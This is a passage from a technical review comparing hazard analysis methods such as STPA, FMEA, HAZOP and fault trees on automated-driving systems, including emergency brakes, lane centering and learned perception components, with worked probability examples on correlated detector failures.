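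The analysts followed no fixed rule when they merged 41 cells into 22 hazards. For eight of the signals, the grid marks both a missing signal and a wrong one as harmful. The analysts listed these as two hazards for four signals, including object detection, and as one hazard for the other four, including the car's own sensors. Listing one hazard for each of the eight signals would have given a total of 18, and listing two for each would have given 26. The analysts never listed a late signal as a separate hazard, although the grid marks it as harmful in all 14 rows. By contrast, signals that come too early or stop too soon account for four of the 22 hazards: the three cases of unneeded braking and the warning that stops too soon.

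Some of the 22 hazards can cause others. If the object detector sends nothing (hazard 1a), the object status goes missing (6a), followed by the collision assessment (7a) and the brake signal (9a). The table of causes shows these connections. A remedy for the missing detector output would therefore help with all four hazards.

FMEA totals also depend on what the analyst counts. Beer's 21 entries describe only nine different effects on the car, so counting effects would give nine findings. In six of the entries, the effect is that the driver gets no warning of a potential danger.

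Other STPAs of emergency brakes divide the problem differently. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a published expert analysis as a baseline for testing whether ChatGPT could help with STPA. The baseline lists only two hazards: missing, faulty or misused braking, and inadequate, inaccurate, late or missing sensor signals. It identifies four unsafe control actions for the brake command and stops before the loss scenarios.

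*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) lists an unsafe distance to vehicles and pedestrians as a hazard, which is a state of the whole system, as the handbook requires. It classes both braking and detecting an imminent collision as control actions of the emergency brake. A missed pedestrian is therefore a failed control action in this paper, whereas it is a hazard in the baseline of Qi and colleagues and the start of a chain of hazards in the STPA by Sulaman and Abbas. An FMEA would overlap differently with each of these three analyses, even if all the analysts understood the brake equally well.

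### Hazard types

Sulaman and colleagues gave more weight to the types of hazards each method found than to the totals. They sorted the hazards into five categories: component interaction, software, human, component and system. A hazard could belong to more than one category. They chose these categories because STPA's developers claim that it finds more component interaction, software and human hazards than older methods. Sulaman again did the first sorting, and Beer reviewed it.

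The paper gives its results as percentages. These fit the group sizes in the matching table (11, 11 and 8), not those in the diagram (9, 13 and 8). For instance, 18% is 2 out of 11, but no whole number of hazards out of 9 comes to 18%. The percentages convert to the following counts.

| Type | STPA only (11) | Both methods (11) | FMEA only (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component interaction | 2 (18%) | 3 (27%) | 0 |
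| Software | 8 (72%) | 8 (72%) | 5 (62%) |
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component | 6 (54%) | 9 (81%) | 6 (75%) |
| System | 2 (18%) | 2 (18%) | 2 (25%) |

Sulaman and colleagues write that FMEA found more component failures than STPA, and slightly more system hazards, which they consider surprising given STPA's focus on the system as a whole. Both comparisons use percentages of groups of different sizes. The differences disappear in the raw counts, where each method alone found six component hazards and two system hazards.

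Defenders of STPA would cite the result for interaction hazards. STPA found five, and FMEA found three of the same five. The gap of two could easily be chance. If two interaction hazards were distributed at random among the 19 hazards that only one method found, both would be among the 11 that only STPA found with probability (11 × 10) / (19 × 18), or about 32%.

The gap also depends on how the hazards were classified. None of the eight hazards that only FMEA found was classified as an interaction hazard, although two were the failed handovers between automatic and manual braking, which involve the driver, the pedal and the brake system. Classifying these two as software hazards makes sense because Beer attributed both to software that mishandles events or queues. Another researcher might also have classified them as interaction hazards, and FMEA alone would then have found as many interaction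 hazards as STPA alone.

The study contradicts a common claim that FMEA and fault trees cannot identify software errors, which Sulaman and colleagues cite from work by STPA's developers. Beer named a software defect as a possible cause in 17 of his 21 FMEA entries, partly because he combined ordinary FMEA with software FMEA, a variant of the method for programs, which do not wear out but can behave incorrectly.

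The lack of human-error hazards is weak evidence about either method. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system may involve little human input, but the driver has to react to the warning and can override the brakes, and the shared diagram leaves out the driver. The STPA treats the driver's reaction as a signal from the brake pedal, and lists a broken pedal sensor and lost or delayed communication as the possible causes of problems with that signal. Neither analysis covers a driver who ignores the warning because of too many false alarms.

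The five categories also omit functional insufficiencies, though the idea partly appears in two places. Beer's entry on collision probability includes a failure to take the surroundings into account, and one STPA hazard has an inadequate assessment algorithm among its causes. The causes given for object detection are breakdowns, software defects, malfunctions and communication errors. If a network failed to recognise someone in a wheelchair because few training images showed wheelchairs, the failure would have to go under "malfunction", and a designer couldn't tell from that label what to fix.

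### Causes

Sulaman and colleagues consider STPA clearly better in only one area, the causes it identifies. For a transmission that does not shift down, Beer's FMEA lists a software defect or a failure in the communication software. The STPA lists a failed component in the torque controller, a missing instruction to reduce torque, a communication error with no signal, and a delayed signal. The missing instruction is the most useful addition because it points to a fault elsewhere in the system.

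Much of the extra detail is repetition, however. "Communication error (no signal)" and delayed communication each appear under 14 of the 22 hazards. An incomplete or incorrect process model appears under nine hazards, mostly without an explanation of what the model lacks. A checklist makes an analyst unlikely to forget delays altogether, and Beer mentioned communication problems less consistently. But a designer can't learn from these entries how long a delay must be to matter.

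The two methods also list causes for different purposes. Beer needed only enough detail to estimate how probable each failure was, and Sulaman and colleagues judge that he had enough. His worksheet also lists a remedy for every entry, usually functional tests of a certain intensity and often a code review. The STPA listed causes but not the requirements that normally follow from them.

### A comparison of four methods

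Sun, Li and Zio observe that an autonomous vehicle combines many interacting systems, while engineers have mostly used the conventional methods on standalone systems. They consider four methods for analysing an automatic emergency brake that detects objects, warns the driver and then brakes partially or fully. HAZOP and FMEA are the traditional methods, and STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) are the newer ones. Analysts using FRAM describe a system as linked functions and look for ways that ordinary variations in several of them could combine into an unexpected outcome.

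Sun, Li and Zio use the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, from information systems research, to judge how suitable each method is for autonomous vehicles. The theory explains whether people take up a new tool by how useful they expect it to be, how much effort it demands, whether colleagues expect them to use it, and whether they have the necessary support. They then discuss the advantages of all four methods and the possibility of combining them.

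This kind of evidence matters to an engineer choosing a method, because a method finds no hazards if nobody on the team is willing to use it. However, the evidence cannot show which method finds more real hazards, since an easy method with good software could score well and still miss most of the important ones.

Sulaman and colleagues did a similar assessment with an older, related theory. Their assessment has a further difficulty because each analyst rated the method he had used himself. In the FMEA, Beer found it easy to divide up the system and assign the functions, moderately difficult to find failure modes and hard to rate the risks. In the STPA, Sulaman found the unsafe commands easy to identify, thanks to the guide words, and the causes hard because there were so many. Both said they were confident in their results. Their confidence is a poor measure of completeness, because even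 under the loosest matching above, the STPA list lacks at least a quarter of the FMEA list's items and the FMEA list lacks nearly a quarter of the STPA list's.

Sun, Li and Zio describe a system that uses sensors around the car to detect objects on the road, but they don't mention a neural network or training data. Neither braking comparison covers how developers built a learned component, unlike DeepSTPA, the extended method in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*.

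### Agreement between the two studies, and attempts to repeat them

Both studies favour combining methods. Sulaman and colleagues support this better because they identify specific items that appear in only one method's list, such as the false braking in the STPA and the failed handover in the FMEA.

Sun, Li and Zio start from the idea that newer methods may suit complex, interacting systems better. Sulaman and colleagues had reason to expect the same, but they found no type of hazard that only one of the two methods they compared could identify. This one small result is weak evidence against the idea, because their system was fairly simple and their STPA left out the driver.

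Neither study includes fault trees. The closest candidate is a 2023 comparison of fault trees and STPA for brake-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace the mechanical or hydraulic link to the brakes. It is listed in the references of *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025). *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system* (Xia, Xi and colleagues, 2022) compares STPA with a functional safety analysis of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Brake-by-wire and adaptive cruise control are related to emergency braking, but results from them do not confirm or refute the emergency braking findings.

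A limited search found no repeat of either braking study, though the four-method comparison has attracted interest, with 56 Scopus citations shown in the record at Zio's university. Sulaman and colleagues describe a better design, in which two or more teams of three or four analysts would each use one method. Experienced analysts would draw up a comprehensive list of the system's hazards, and researchers could measure each method against that list instead of against the other method.

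## Government and industry analyses of automated driving

Sulaman and colleagues carried out the FMEA and the STPA of an emergency brake separately so that they could compare them. Engineers writing the safety requirements for a car have less reason to separate the methods, because they need one complete list and it matters little which method supplied each item. Three analyses of cars that steer themselves come from this more practical setting. One was for the US road safety agency NHTSA, one drew on BMW's own safety work, and one took place at the car parts supplier Continental.

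ISO 26262 plays a part in all three. In the early steps of this standard, a team lists the hazards of a planned system, rates them and turns them into safety goals, which are requirements for the car as a whole. More detailed requirements for the parts follow later. Engineers call the listing and rating a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The rating is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. It combines the severity of the injury (S1 to S3), exposure, or how often the car is in the situation (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). In the standard's table, the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers:

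S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

A lower sum calls only for ordinary quality management.

### Three methods on one lane centering system

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) analyses a generic system that continuously steers a car along a path within its lane. The report comes from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. Sensors such as cameras detect the lane markings, and a control module works out how far the car is from its intended path and requests a correction, usually from the steering. The analysis covers automation levels 1 to 5, from a car that helps the driver steer to one that drives itself everywhere.

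The team used HAZOP and the first part of STPA, up to the unsafe control actions, to find hazards. It then used FMEA and the rest of STPA to find their causes.

| Stage | Method | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | HAZOP | 153 malfunctions, 113 of them hazardous; 5 hazards |
| Hazards | STPA, first part | 48 unsafe control actions; 6 hazards |
| Causes | FMEA | 53 failure modes with 211 possible faults |
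| Causes | STPA, second part | 1,005 causal factors |
| Combined result | All three, plus industry practice | 5 safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements, 26 additional safety requirements |

For the HAZOP, Becker and colleagues listed 24 functions of the system, such as detecting the left lane marking, and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "less than intended" and "not requested". The FMEA also started from functions. They left out the occurrence and detection scores because there is no data for them in a generic design, so the FMEA has no risk priority numbers.

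The STPA covers six commands, three from the control module and three from the driver. For the steering command, the team considered whether the correction would move the car towards its path or away from it, and which of four possible requests other systems in the car were making. In each of the eight resulting situations, the team checked nine ways of giving or withholding the command, including too much, too little and too late. It then reduced these 72 combinations with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which merges combinations that differ only in something irrelevant. For example, withholding a correction towards the path is dangerous whatever the other systems request, so four combinations become one unsafe control action. This left 11 unsafe control actions for the steering command.

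The team shortened the STPA by using one steering command for both directions. It did not similarly shorten the HAZOP, which treats the left and right lane markings as separate functions with seven malfunctions each. Comparing the HAZOP's 113 hazardous malfunctions with the STPA's 48 unsafe control actions would therefore partly measure how much the team had shortened each list.

### The sixth hazard

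Five hazards appear in both the HAZOP and the STPA: too little steering correction, too much steering correction, an unexpected shutdown, a badly managed handover between driver and system, and interference with other systems in the car. The STPA added a sixth, in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. The analysts decided that this was a case of a badly managed handover and merged the two. The five remaining hazards became the five safety goals.

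The HAZOP tables, in the appendix volume of NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), also include the danger behind the sixth hazard. One entry is a system that switches itself off while the driver is not paying attention. The team assigned this entry to two of the shared hazards, too little correction and a badly managed handover, whereas in the STPA they had named it as a separate hazard.

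The hazard in this HAZOP entry involves no malfunction. Becker and colleagues assume that lane centering at levels 1 and 2 switches off when the driver stops paying attention, as products on the market did, so a system that hands the steering to a distracted driver is working as designed. The HAZOP identified this hazard because the analysts considered what would happen if the function worked as designed at a bad moment, although defenders of STPA would expect a method that looks for malfunctions to miss such a case.

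Otherwise, the agreement on hazards proves little, because almost any two methods would identify that a steering system might steer too much or too little. The team also took its first list of STPA hazards from the literature and engineering experience and only refined it during the analysis, so the steps of STPA did not produce most of the list.

The number of hazardous malfunctions also depends on fine judgements. For the function that switches the system off at the driver's request, Becker and colleagues rate "does not deactivate" as hazardous and "stuck in activated mode" as harmless in their HAZOP tables, although a driver would hardly notice a difference. They note that the malfunctions depend on the analyst's judgement and on how the team defines the system.

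### 211 faults and 1,005 causal factors

The STPA list of causes is almost five times as long as the FMEA list. However, most of its entries are not the kind of finding for which people recommend STPA:

| Category of causal factor | Number | Share of 1,005 |
|---|---|---|
| External disturbances | 312 | 31% |
| Hazardous interaction with other components in the car | 289 | 29% |
| Faulty connections and data links between sensors, controller and actuators | 196 | 20% |
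| Software errors | 29 | 3% |
| Incomplete or incorrect process model or calibration | 27 | 3% |
| All others | 152 | 15% |

The checklist in the appendices shows that the second row mostly covers ways for one part to damage or disturb another, which usually result in a component failure, rather than interaction hazards. The items include heat from a neighbouring part, electrical interference, vibration, moisture and cables that rub against something. Many of them, including interference, vibration and moisture, also appear under external disturbances. The team applied the checklist to each component and connection in its diagram, so every cable added to the total. The team had also extended the list of guidewords for causes from 17 to 26.

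The FMEA groups causes more coarsely than the STPA checklist. It has a single entry for hardware faults in the control module, with sensors, integrated circuits and circuit boards as examples. The STPA checklist splits hardware faults in a controller into eight kinds, including overheating, faulty memory and a faulty internal clock.

Becker and colleagues report 211 FMEA faults and 1,005 STPA causal factors but do not match the entries, so the overlap is unknown. If each fault could match only one causal factor, at least 794 causal factors (79%) would be missing from the FMEA. But a broad entry such as "hardware fault" could match many causal factors, so the true figure could be much lower. The totals also do not show whether the STPA list includes all of the FMEA faults.

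Some of the STPA entries support the case for the method. In one, the control module misjudges how far another system is already turning the car. For instance, it may ignore the effect of the stability control, which brakes the wheels on one side. Even if neither system malfunctions, together they can turn the car too far. The FMEA includes a fault in the algorithm that calculates the steering correction, and a generous reader would count this as a match. A programmer would learn much more from the STPA entry, because it identifies the quantity missing from the calculation.

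The number of causes in a category is also a poor guide to how much trouble it causes on the road. The Volpe team read 12 complaints that car owners had sent to NHTSA about lane keeping or lane centering. The most common problem was that the system was unavailable or did not intervene when the driver needed it. When a complaint gave a cause, it was usually a software error, a category with only 29 of the 1,005 causal factors. The complaints are weak evidence because there are only 12 and they came from people without technical training. They are also not an independent test of the analyses, because the team had used them to look for possible failures. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that the 312 external disturbances are the largest danger.

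### What a joint analysis hides

The lane centering study used HAZOP to find hazards, FMEA to find causes, and STPA to find both. The FMEA started from the merged list of hazards, so its analysts already had the results of the HAZOP and the first half of the STPA. Sharing results this way is sensible engineering, but nobody can tell from this study what an FMEA team working alone would have missed.

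It is even harder to tell which method produced the requirements. The report's abstract describes both groups of requirements as an output of STPA, but the main text says the team combined the FMEA and the STPA with ISO 26262 and industry practice. The main text is more plausible because one requirement, to detect electronic failures in the control module, could have come from either method, and another, to meet ISO 26262's numerical targets for hardware faults, needs no hazard analysis.

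The 26 additional requirements are outside the early steps of ISO 26262. They include preventing unauthorised access, resolving conflicting requests to switch the system on and off, and wording alerts so that they do not confuse the driver or cause panic. Becker and colleagues also drew on a US military safety standard for this group, and they do not give the origin of each item. These requirements may therefore not have come from STPA, even though they involve people and interactions more than broken parts.

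The report proposes tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults. In the tests for the handover and for coordination with other systems, every such fault is labelled with the number of at least one STPA causal factor. These labels can mislead, because they show only that a fault is on the STPA list. Several of the faults are short circuits, broken connections or losses of power, and the FMEA worksheet also contains short circuits and broken connections.

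Recording which method produced each entry before merging the lists would have avoided much of this confusion with little extra work. Nanda and colleagues did something similar for the stall warning system. The lane centering data may still be usable, because the appendices contain the full FMEA and the full list of causal factors. Researchers could match the two lists, as Sulaman and colleagues did for the emergency brake, but the analyses would still come from people who knew each other's results.

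### STPA requirements against BMW's safety goals

*Eignung und Anwendung der Gefahrenanalyse STPA zur Erarbeitung eines umfassenden Sicherheitsnachweises* (Kölln, 2023) is a German doctoral thesis on STPA for automated vehicles. Kölln kept the two sets of results separate. The STPA covers cars at level 4, which drive themselves under certain conditions, and at level 5. Its control structure includes the car, the manufacturer, the legislature and the authorities that carry out the law. The analysis took about 560 hours, on top of about 593 hours spent learning the method and practising it on other systems. Kölln went through the analysis five times and stopped when another round added little.

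The study compared STPA with a HARA that BMW supplied for a self-driving function called Urban Pilot. The HARA used brainstorming, expert judgement and HAZOP to find hazards. This is a standard automotive process, so the study does not directly compare STPA with FMEA or fault trees.

STPA requirements are more detailed than safety goals but less detailed than the requirements in a finished ISO 26262 safety concept. Only BMW's safety goals were complete at the time, so Kölln compared the STPA requirements with those. A requirement counted as a match if its meaning fitted a safety goal, with some room for interpretation, even if the wording differed. Several requirements could match the same goal. Kölln recorded whether each requirement matched a goal, but did not judge whether the requirements matched to a goal together covered everything in it.

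Kölln gives no percentages for matching and unmatched requirements, arguing that numbers would not capture the result under these conditions. This is reasonable, since one broad goal can cover a dozen narrow requirements, but readers cannot tell whether the new requirements were a handful or the majority.

The thesis reports that the STPA also led to BMW's safety goals and produced requirements that fitted none of them. It missed one requirement from the BMW analysis, which counts against the claim that STPA finds everything the established methods find. Kölln describes the additions by topic, listing those that the STPA raised or examined more fully:

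| Field | Main topics |
|---|---|
| Functional safety | Late, incompatible or manipulated data; communication with people in and around the car; software updates; changes of driving mode; organisation of risk management |
| Safety of the intended functionality | Servicing; recognising a crash and helping afterwards; communication, updates and changes of mode again |
| Cybersecurity | Access rights; authorisation of updates; changes of mode again |

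The last two rows partly reflect the scope of the comparison, since the BMW analysis covered only functional safety. Its omission of security problems is therefore not evidence against the methods BMW used. The first row is a better test because both analyses covered functional safety.

Some of these additions may be less new than they look, because BMW's work was at an early stage and its more detailed requirements might have covered several of the same topics. Safety goals can leave out topics that more detailed requirements cover. In the lane centering study, none of the five safety goals mentions data links, but two of the functional safety requirements concern communication, one of which is to report a fault in the data link to the lane centering system.

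The STPA added changes of driving mode, among other topics, to BMW's results. In the lane centering study, however, the HAZOP also identified the handover between driver and system as a hazard, so HAZOP can find this problem. Its absence from BMW's safety goals may reflect that team's choices, the stage of the project or the type of car.

Other STPA requirements arose from the wide control structure. One is that a driver who takes over from the car must be able to drive it safely. Kölln notes that a licence does not prove this, because someone who has relied on automation for years may be out of practice. Another requirement covers which equipment should be on or off after a crash. For example, the air conditioning should stop if it would draw smoke into the cabin but keep running if the temperature outside is life-threatening. Analysts who consider only broken parts could easily miss both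 requirements.

Experts estimated that BMW's HARA had taken considerably longer than the STPA, but the thesis gives no hours for the HARA. Of the STPA's 560 hours, finding the unsafe control actions took 36% and deriving requirements from them took 42%. Drawing the control structure, the diagram on which most of the later findings depend, took only 4%.

### One method, two very different sets of totals

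Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, applied STPA to a fully automated car under development at Continental. They report 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios, and conclude that STPA is effective and efficient. The numbers sound impressive until one sets them beside the STPA from the lane centering study:

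| STPA output | Lane centering | Fully automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Losses or accidents | 1 | 24 |
| Hazards | 6 | 176 |
| Unsafe control actions | 48 | 27 |
| Causal factors or unsafe scenarios | 1,005 | 129 |

The fully automated car does far more than keep to a lane, and its STPA lists 176 hazards, 29 times as many as the lane centering analysis. Yet the lane centering analysis lists nearly eight times as many causes. These differences don't show which team searched more thoroughly, because the two teams classified similar material differently. One of the 176 hazards is that the car loses steering control because it receives a wrong torque value. Under the *STPA Handbook*, the wrong value would be a cause, and the list of hazards would be far shorter. Becker and colleagues also used a single loss, a crash, while the Continental analysis lists separate accidents for different circumstances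 and causes.

A total of 176 would not show how STPA compares with another method even if the team had followed the handbook. If an FMEA of the same car had produced 100 findings, the STPA might have included all, half or none of them and still totaled 176. To measure relative coverage, researchers need a list of findings from each method and a rule for matching them.

The Continental project's two analyses fed into each other, so it could not supply a second list of hazards. The team first used STPA to find accidents and hazards, then rated those hazards in a HARA. The HARA also described driving situations, which the team used to find unsafe control actions and their causes. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues write that STPA can identify more types of hazard than a HARA, including hazards without any component failure. They base this on what each method is designed to find and do not measure the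 difference. They planned a future study with Continental's safety engineers.

The analysis gives concrete reasons for using STPA and the HARA together. STPA requires a process model but gives little guidance on what to put in it, and the HARA's driving situations helped identify variables such as road type. The HARA also provided ratings, which STPA lacks.

These ratings also depend on the team. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rated a loss of steering on a highway as S3, E3 and C3, which sum to 9 and give ASIL C. Becker and colleagues rated highway driving as E4, so a car leaving its lane on a highway, with the same severity and controllability, reached a sum of 10 and ASIL D.

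### Where the learned component would be

In a current car, a neural network would probably detect the lane markings or obstacles. None of the three analyses includes such a network as a separate component. Becker and colleagues combine the cameras and other devices into a box called "lane detection sensors". They also exclude perception failures unless a fault in the electronics caused them, so their analysis doesn't cover a network that misreads a faded line in low sun.

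The HAZOP partly avoids this exclusion because it examines the effects of a malfunction without specifying the cause. For example, an undetected lane marking leads to the same hazards whether the fault is in a cable or a neural network. Of the 113 hazardous malfunctions in the HAZOP, 57 concern detecting the road, its markings and other traffic, or detecting sensor failures.

The STPA causes cover this point in much less detail. One would expect a network's mistakes to fall under the three categories for sensor measurements that are missing or incorrect, inaccurate, or late. Together these categories contain 12 of the 1,005 causal factors, and the only specific cause on the checklist for all three is a badly aligned or positioned sensor. The checklist includes causes as specific as moisture in a connector, but it has no entry for training images that lacked worn lane markings.

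Perception appears again in the 26 additional requirements, one of which is that the control module must detect perception failures, such as those caused by bad weather, poor lighting, old road markings and skid marks. These are functional insufficiencies, but the requirement does not specify how to detect them. If a network classifies a skid mark as a lane line with high confidence, the control module needs another source of information to recognise the mistake.

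Continental's paper groups cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, in a block called "Sense", which supplies a model of the surroundings to the planning software. The published examples of hazards include failing to detect a moving obstacle ahead and wrong data in the model of the surroundings. Both would include mistakes by a learned detector, but the paper does not trace them to training data or to the conditions in which detection fails.

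Kölln also treats the sensors and the control systems as whole units in the control loops. Even so, the resulting requirements come closest to describing what a learned detector must do. The car must distinguish objects it may drive over, such as a plastic sheet, from those it may not, such as bricks, because braking hard for the sheet could be more dangerous than driving over it. It must also obey police officers and firefighters but not people who merely look like them. An engineer could test either requirement with pictures of sheets, bricks and uniforms, but the analysis does not show which of them the detector is likely to confuse.

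## Analyses that look inside the learned component

To find out which objects a detector is likely to confuse, analysts have to look at how developers trained it and how it processes images. The braking and driving studies above examine only the detector's output, not how the detector produces it. A smaller group of analyses also examines training data, network layers and confidence scores.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, give a recent list of what can go wrong there. They take five limitations of neural networks from earlier work and attach a hazard to each:

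| Weak point | Meaning | Example of harm in a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The network does badly on scenes unlike its training data | It misses an object in unfamiliar conditions |
| Efficiency | The network needs so much computing that its output may be late | The car brakes or steers too late |
| Explainability | Developers cannot follow how the network reaches an output | Failure modes stay hidden until the car is in use |
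| Plausibility | The network is confident of things that cannot be real, such as a pedestrian floating in the air | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre |
| Robustness | Small changes to the input, including deliberate ones, change the output | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road |

Pavlitska and colleagues rated the hazards with a HARA and a matching analysis of cyberattacks, and acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. The list is more useful than the ratings. Four of its five items are functional insufficiencies. The fifth, poor explainability, harms nobody directly but makes the other four harder for both hazard analysts and developers to find. Pavlitska and colleagues also separate weaknesses that come from poor data, labels or training, which developers can often repair, from weaknesses inherent in neural networks. Engineers cannot determine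 which of these weaknesses to look for from an analysis that stops at "the detector misses a pedestrian".

### STPA extended to training and network layers

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, which introduced DeepSTPA, begins with a survey of 31 papers, selected from 144. Only two include the development process in their control structures, and none divides a learned component into smaller parts. One combines STPA with fault trees, for a group of mobile robots. The selection was broad, since it includes the four-method braking comparison by Sun, Li and Zio, which doesn't mention a neural network.

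DeepSTPA keeps the usual steps of STPA but extends the control structure with control loops for the stages of development, normally data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. In these loops, the developers are controllers, and their design decisions are control actions that can be unsafe. DeepSTPA also replaces the single box for the learned component with a diagram of its layers, each passing its result to the next.

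The published case study covers an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward or penalty for the outcome. The developers choose the simulated traffic scenes and write the reward function, which sets the rewards and penalties, instead of collecting a data set. The network inside the brake estimates how much future reward each possible action would bring, and the brake normally carries out the action with the highest estimate.

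The researchers give five examples of unsafe control actions:

| Unsafe control action | Place in the diagram | Visible to plain STPA, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reward function | Preparing the environment | No |
| Wrong hyperparameter (a setting that developers choose before training) | Training | No |
| The learned brake component does not give the correct signal | The car in operation | Yes |
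| The window with which a layer scans its input is too large, or moves in steps that are too big | A layer of the network | No |
| The estimated reward differs from the true maximum | Output of the network | No |

For the wrong reward estimate, they list four possible causes: the network generalises poorly, it tried too few or too many unfamiliar actions during training, it needs very many samples, or rewards were too rare to learn from. The remedies include more varied training data and extra rewards for intermediate steps. An engineer could act on these entries, whereas "the component does not give the correct signal" only restates the problem.

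The comparison with plain STPA is much weaker than the entries. The researchers compared DeepSTPA, their extension, with a baseline they had chosen, an STPA by Sun, Li and Zio of a generic emergency brake. That analysis could not have included a faulty reward function, because the brake has no reward function. The comparison therefore changed both the system and the method. The researchers also gave ratings without counts, saying that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA "partially".

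The five entries also overlap. The size of a layer's scanning window is a hyperparameter, so a window that is too large is one case of a wrong hyperparameter setting. Under the *STPA Handbook*, the wrong reward estimate would be a cause in a loss scenario for the missing brake signal, because an estimate is not a command. An analyst who followed the handbook would list three unsafe control actions instead of five and lose no information.

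Plain STPA can also cover development if the analyst includes it in the control structure. Kölln's control structure for automated vehicles included the manufacturer and the legislature, and two of the 31 surveyed studies modelled the development process. DeepSTPA is best understood as a prompt to draw a larger diagram, which is valuable because the other 29 studies left development out. It is not evidence that STPA finds causes in training that an equally detailed FMEA would miss.

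### A fault tree with 29 basic events

*Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, divides perception into much smaller events than the fault tree for the invented emergency brake does. The top event of Dai's first tree is a collision. Of its 29 basic events, 14 concern perception, including missing a real object, misclassifying it and losing track of it. The others are five sensor failures, three decision-making failures, three motion control failures and four external problems, such as bad weather and cyberattacks.

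The five sensor failures cause a collision only if all five happen together. AND gates join three pairs of perception events, such as low confidence scores and unusual scenes. Each of the other 18 events is enough to cause a collision by itself.

Dai set a limit of 100 FIT for the whole tree, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. Over 10,000 hours of operation, this gives a collision probability of about 0.001. Dai concludes that perception contributes most to the risk of collision, with 46.06 of the 100 FIT.

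However, Dai had assigned the failure rates to the basic events at random, within the limit of 100. The sums therefore mostly reflect how many events each branch has:

| Branch | Events that suffice alone | Total FIT | Average FIT per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | 46.06 | 5.76 |
| Decision-making | 3 | 18.85 | 6.28 |
| Motion control | 3 | 16.16 | 5.39 |
| External problems | 4 | 18.93 | 4.73 |

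Perception events have a lower average rate than decision-making events, but perception leads because it has eight of the 18 events. If all the rates were equal, it would have 44% of the total. If Dai had treated perception as a single basic event, perception would have had one of 11 events and, also with equal rates, a 9% share. Merging its events into the four functions that the thesis describes (combining sensor data, recognising objects, tracking them and locating the car) would have given it four of 14 events, or 29%.

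Dai also presents the rates as targets for designers, which is reasonable because a design team has to divide its risk budget somehow before it has data. The budget sets how much failure each part is allowed, but it is not evidence of what causes collisions.

### Detectors that miss the same people

Finer detail in a fault tree makes the assumption of independence more important, because some of the new events have common causes. Suppose a car has two learned detectors and misses a pedestrian only if both do. Each misses one pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, the AND gate gives

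0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one pedestrian in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that defeats both detectors at once. The shared misses have a probability of 0.001, and each detector has another 0.009 of its own:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108, or about one pedestrian in 900

The car misses nearly 11 times as many people as the fault tree predicted, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the misses. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would hardly help. If all three failed independently, the miss rate would be one in a million, but the shared cause alone keeps it at about one in 1,000.

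The figure of one tenth is invented, but learned detectors can miss the same things for an obvious reason. Two networks trained on the same pictures lack the same examples, even if different companies built them. Using different sensors helps only where the sensors fail in different conditions.

A Bayesian network can represent such a shared cause. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table with its probability for every combination of its direct causes. For the two detectors, an analyst could draw an arrow from "fog" to each of them. Suppose there is fog for one pedestrian in 20, and each detector misses 15% of people in fog and 0.25% otherwise. Then

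one detector: 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0099, or about one in 100

both detectors: 0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0025² ≈ 0.00113, or about one in 880

Here the two detectors' misses are independent within each kind of weather, fog or clear air. They are correlated overall only because both detectors are in the same weather. The network can also be used to infer the weather from the misses. If both detectors have missed someone, the probability that there was fog rises from 5% to over 99%.

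Dai converts both fault trees into Bayesian networks. The top event of the second tree is a failure of object detection. This tree uses test results from an actual learned detector, PointPillars, on KITTI, a public set of camera and laser data from roads. Its ten basic events fall into three groups: triggering conditions (weather and occlusion, where something hides the object), functional insufficiencies such as unfamiliar object types, and failure modes such as missed objects.

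The fault tree had treated missed objects as independent of weather and occlusion, but in the Bayesian network Dai added arrows from both to missed objects. Weather has four states, from sunny to foggy, and occlusion has four levels. Dai then set the top event to "true" and calculated how the other probabilities changed. The last column below is the second percentage divided by the first.

| Event | Probability beforehand | Probability given that detection failed | Ratio |
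|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% | 1.19 |
| Weather | 37.78% | 45.76% | 1.21 |
| Limits of the algorithm that combines sensor data | 18.02% | 23.89% | 1.33 |
| Real object missed | 12.81% | 17.30% | 1.35 |
| Non-existent object reported | 6.07% | 7.91% | 1.30 |

Dai writes that weather and occlusion contribute 45.76% and 58.72% to detection failures. These figures are the probabilities that each condition was present when detection failed. They cannot be shares of the blame, because they add up to more than 100%, and they are high mainly because both conditions are common. Dividing each figure by the condition's overall probability is more informative, since by Bayes' theorem the result is how many times likelier a failure is when the condition is present than on average. By this measure, weather and occlusion rank last of the five, though the order is uncertain because the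 figures for the combining algorithm have margins of two to three percentage points.

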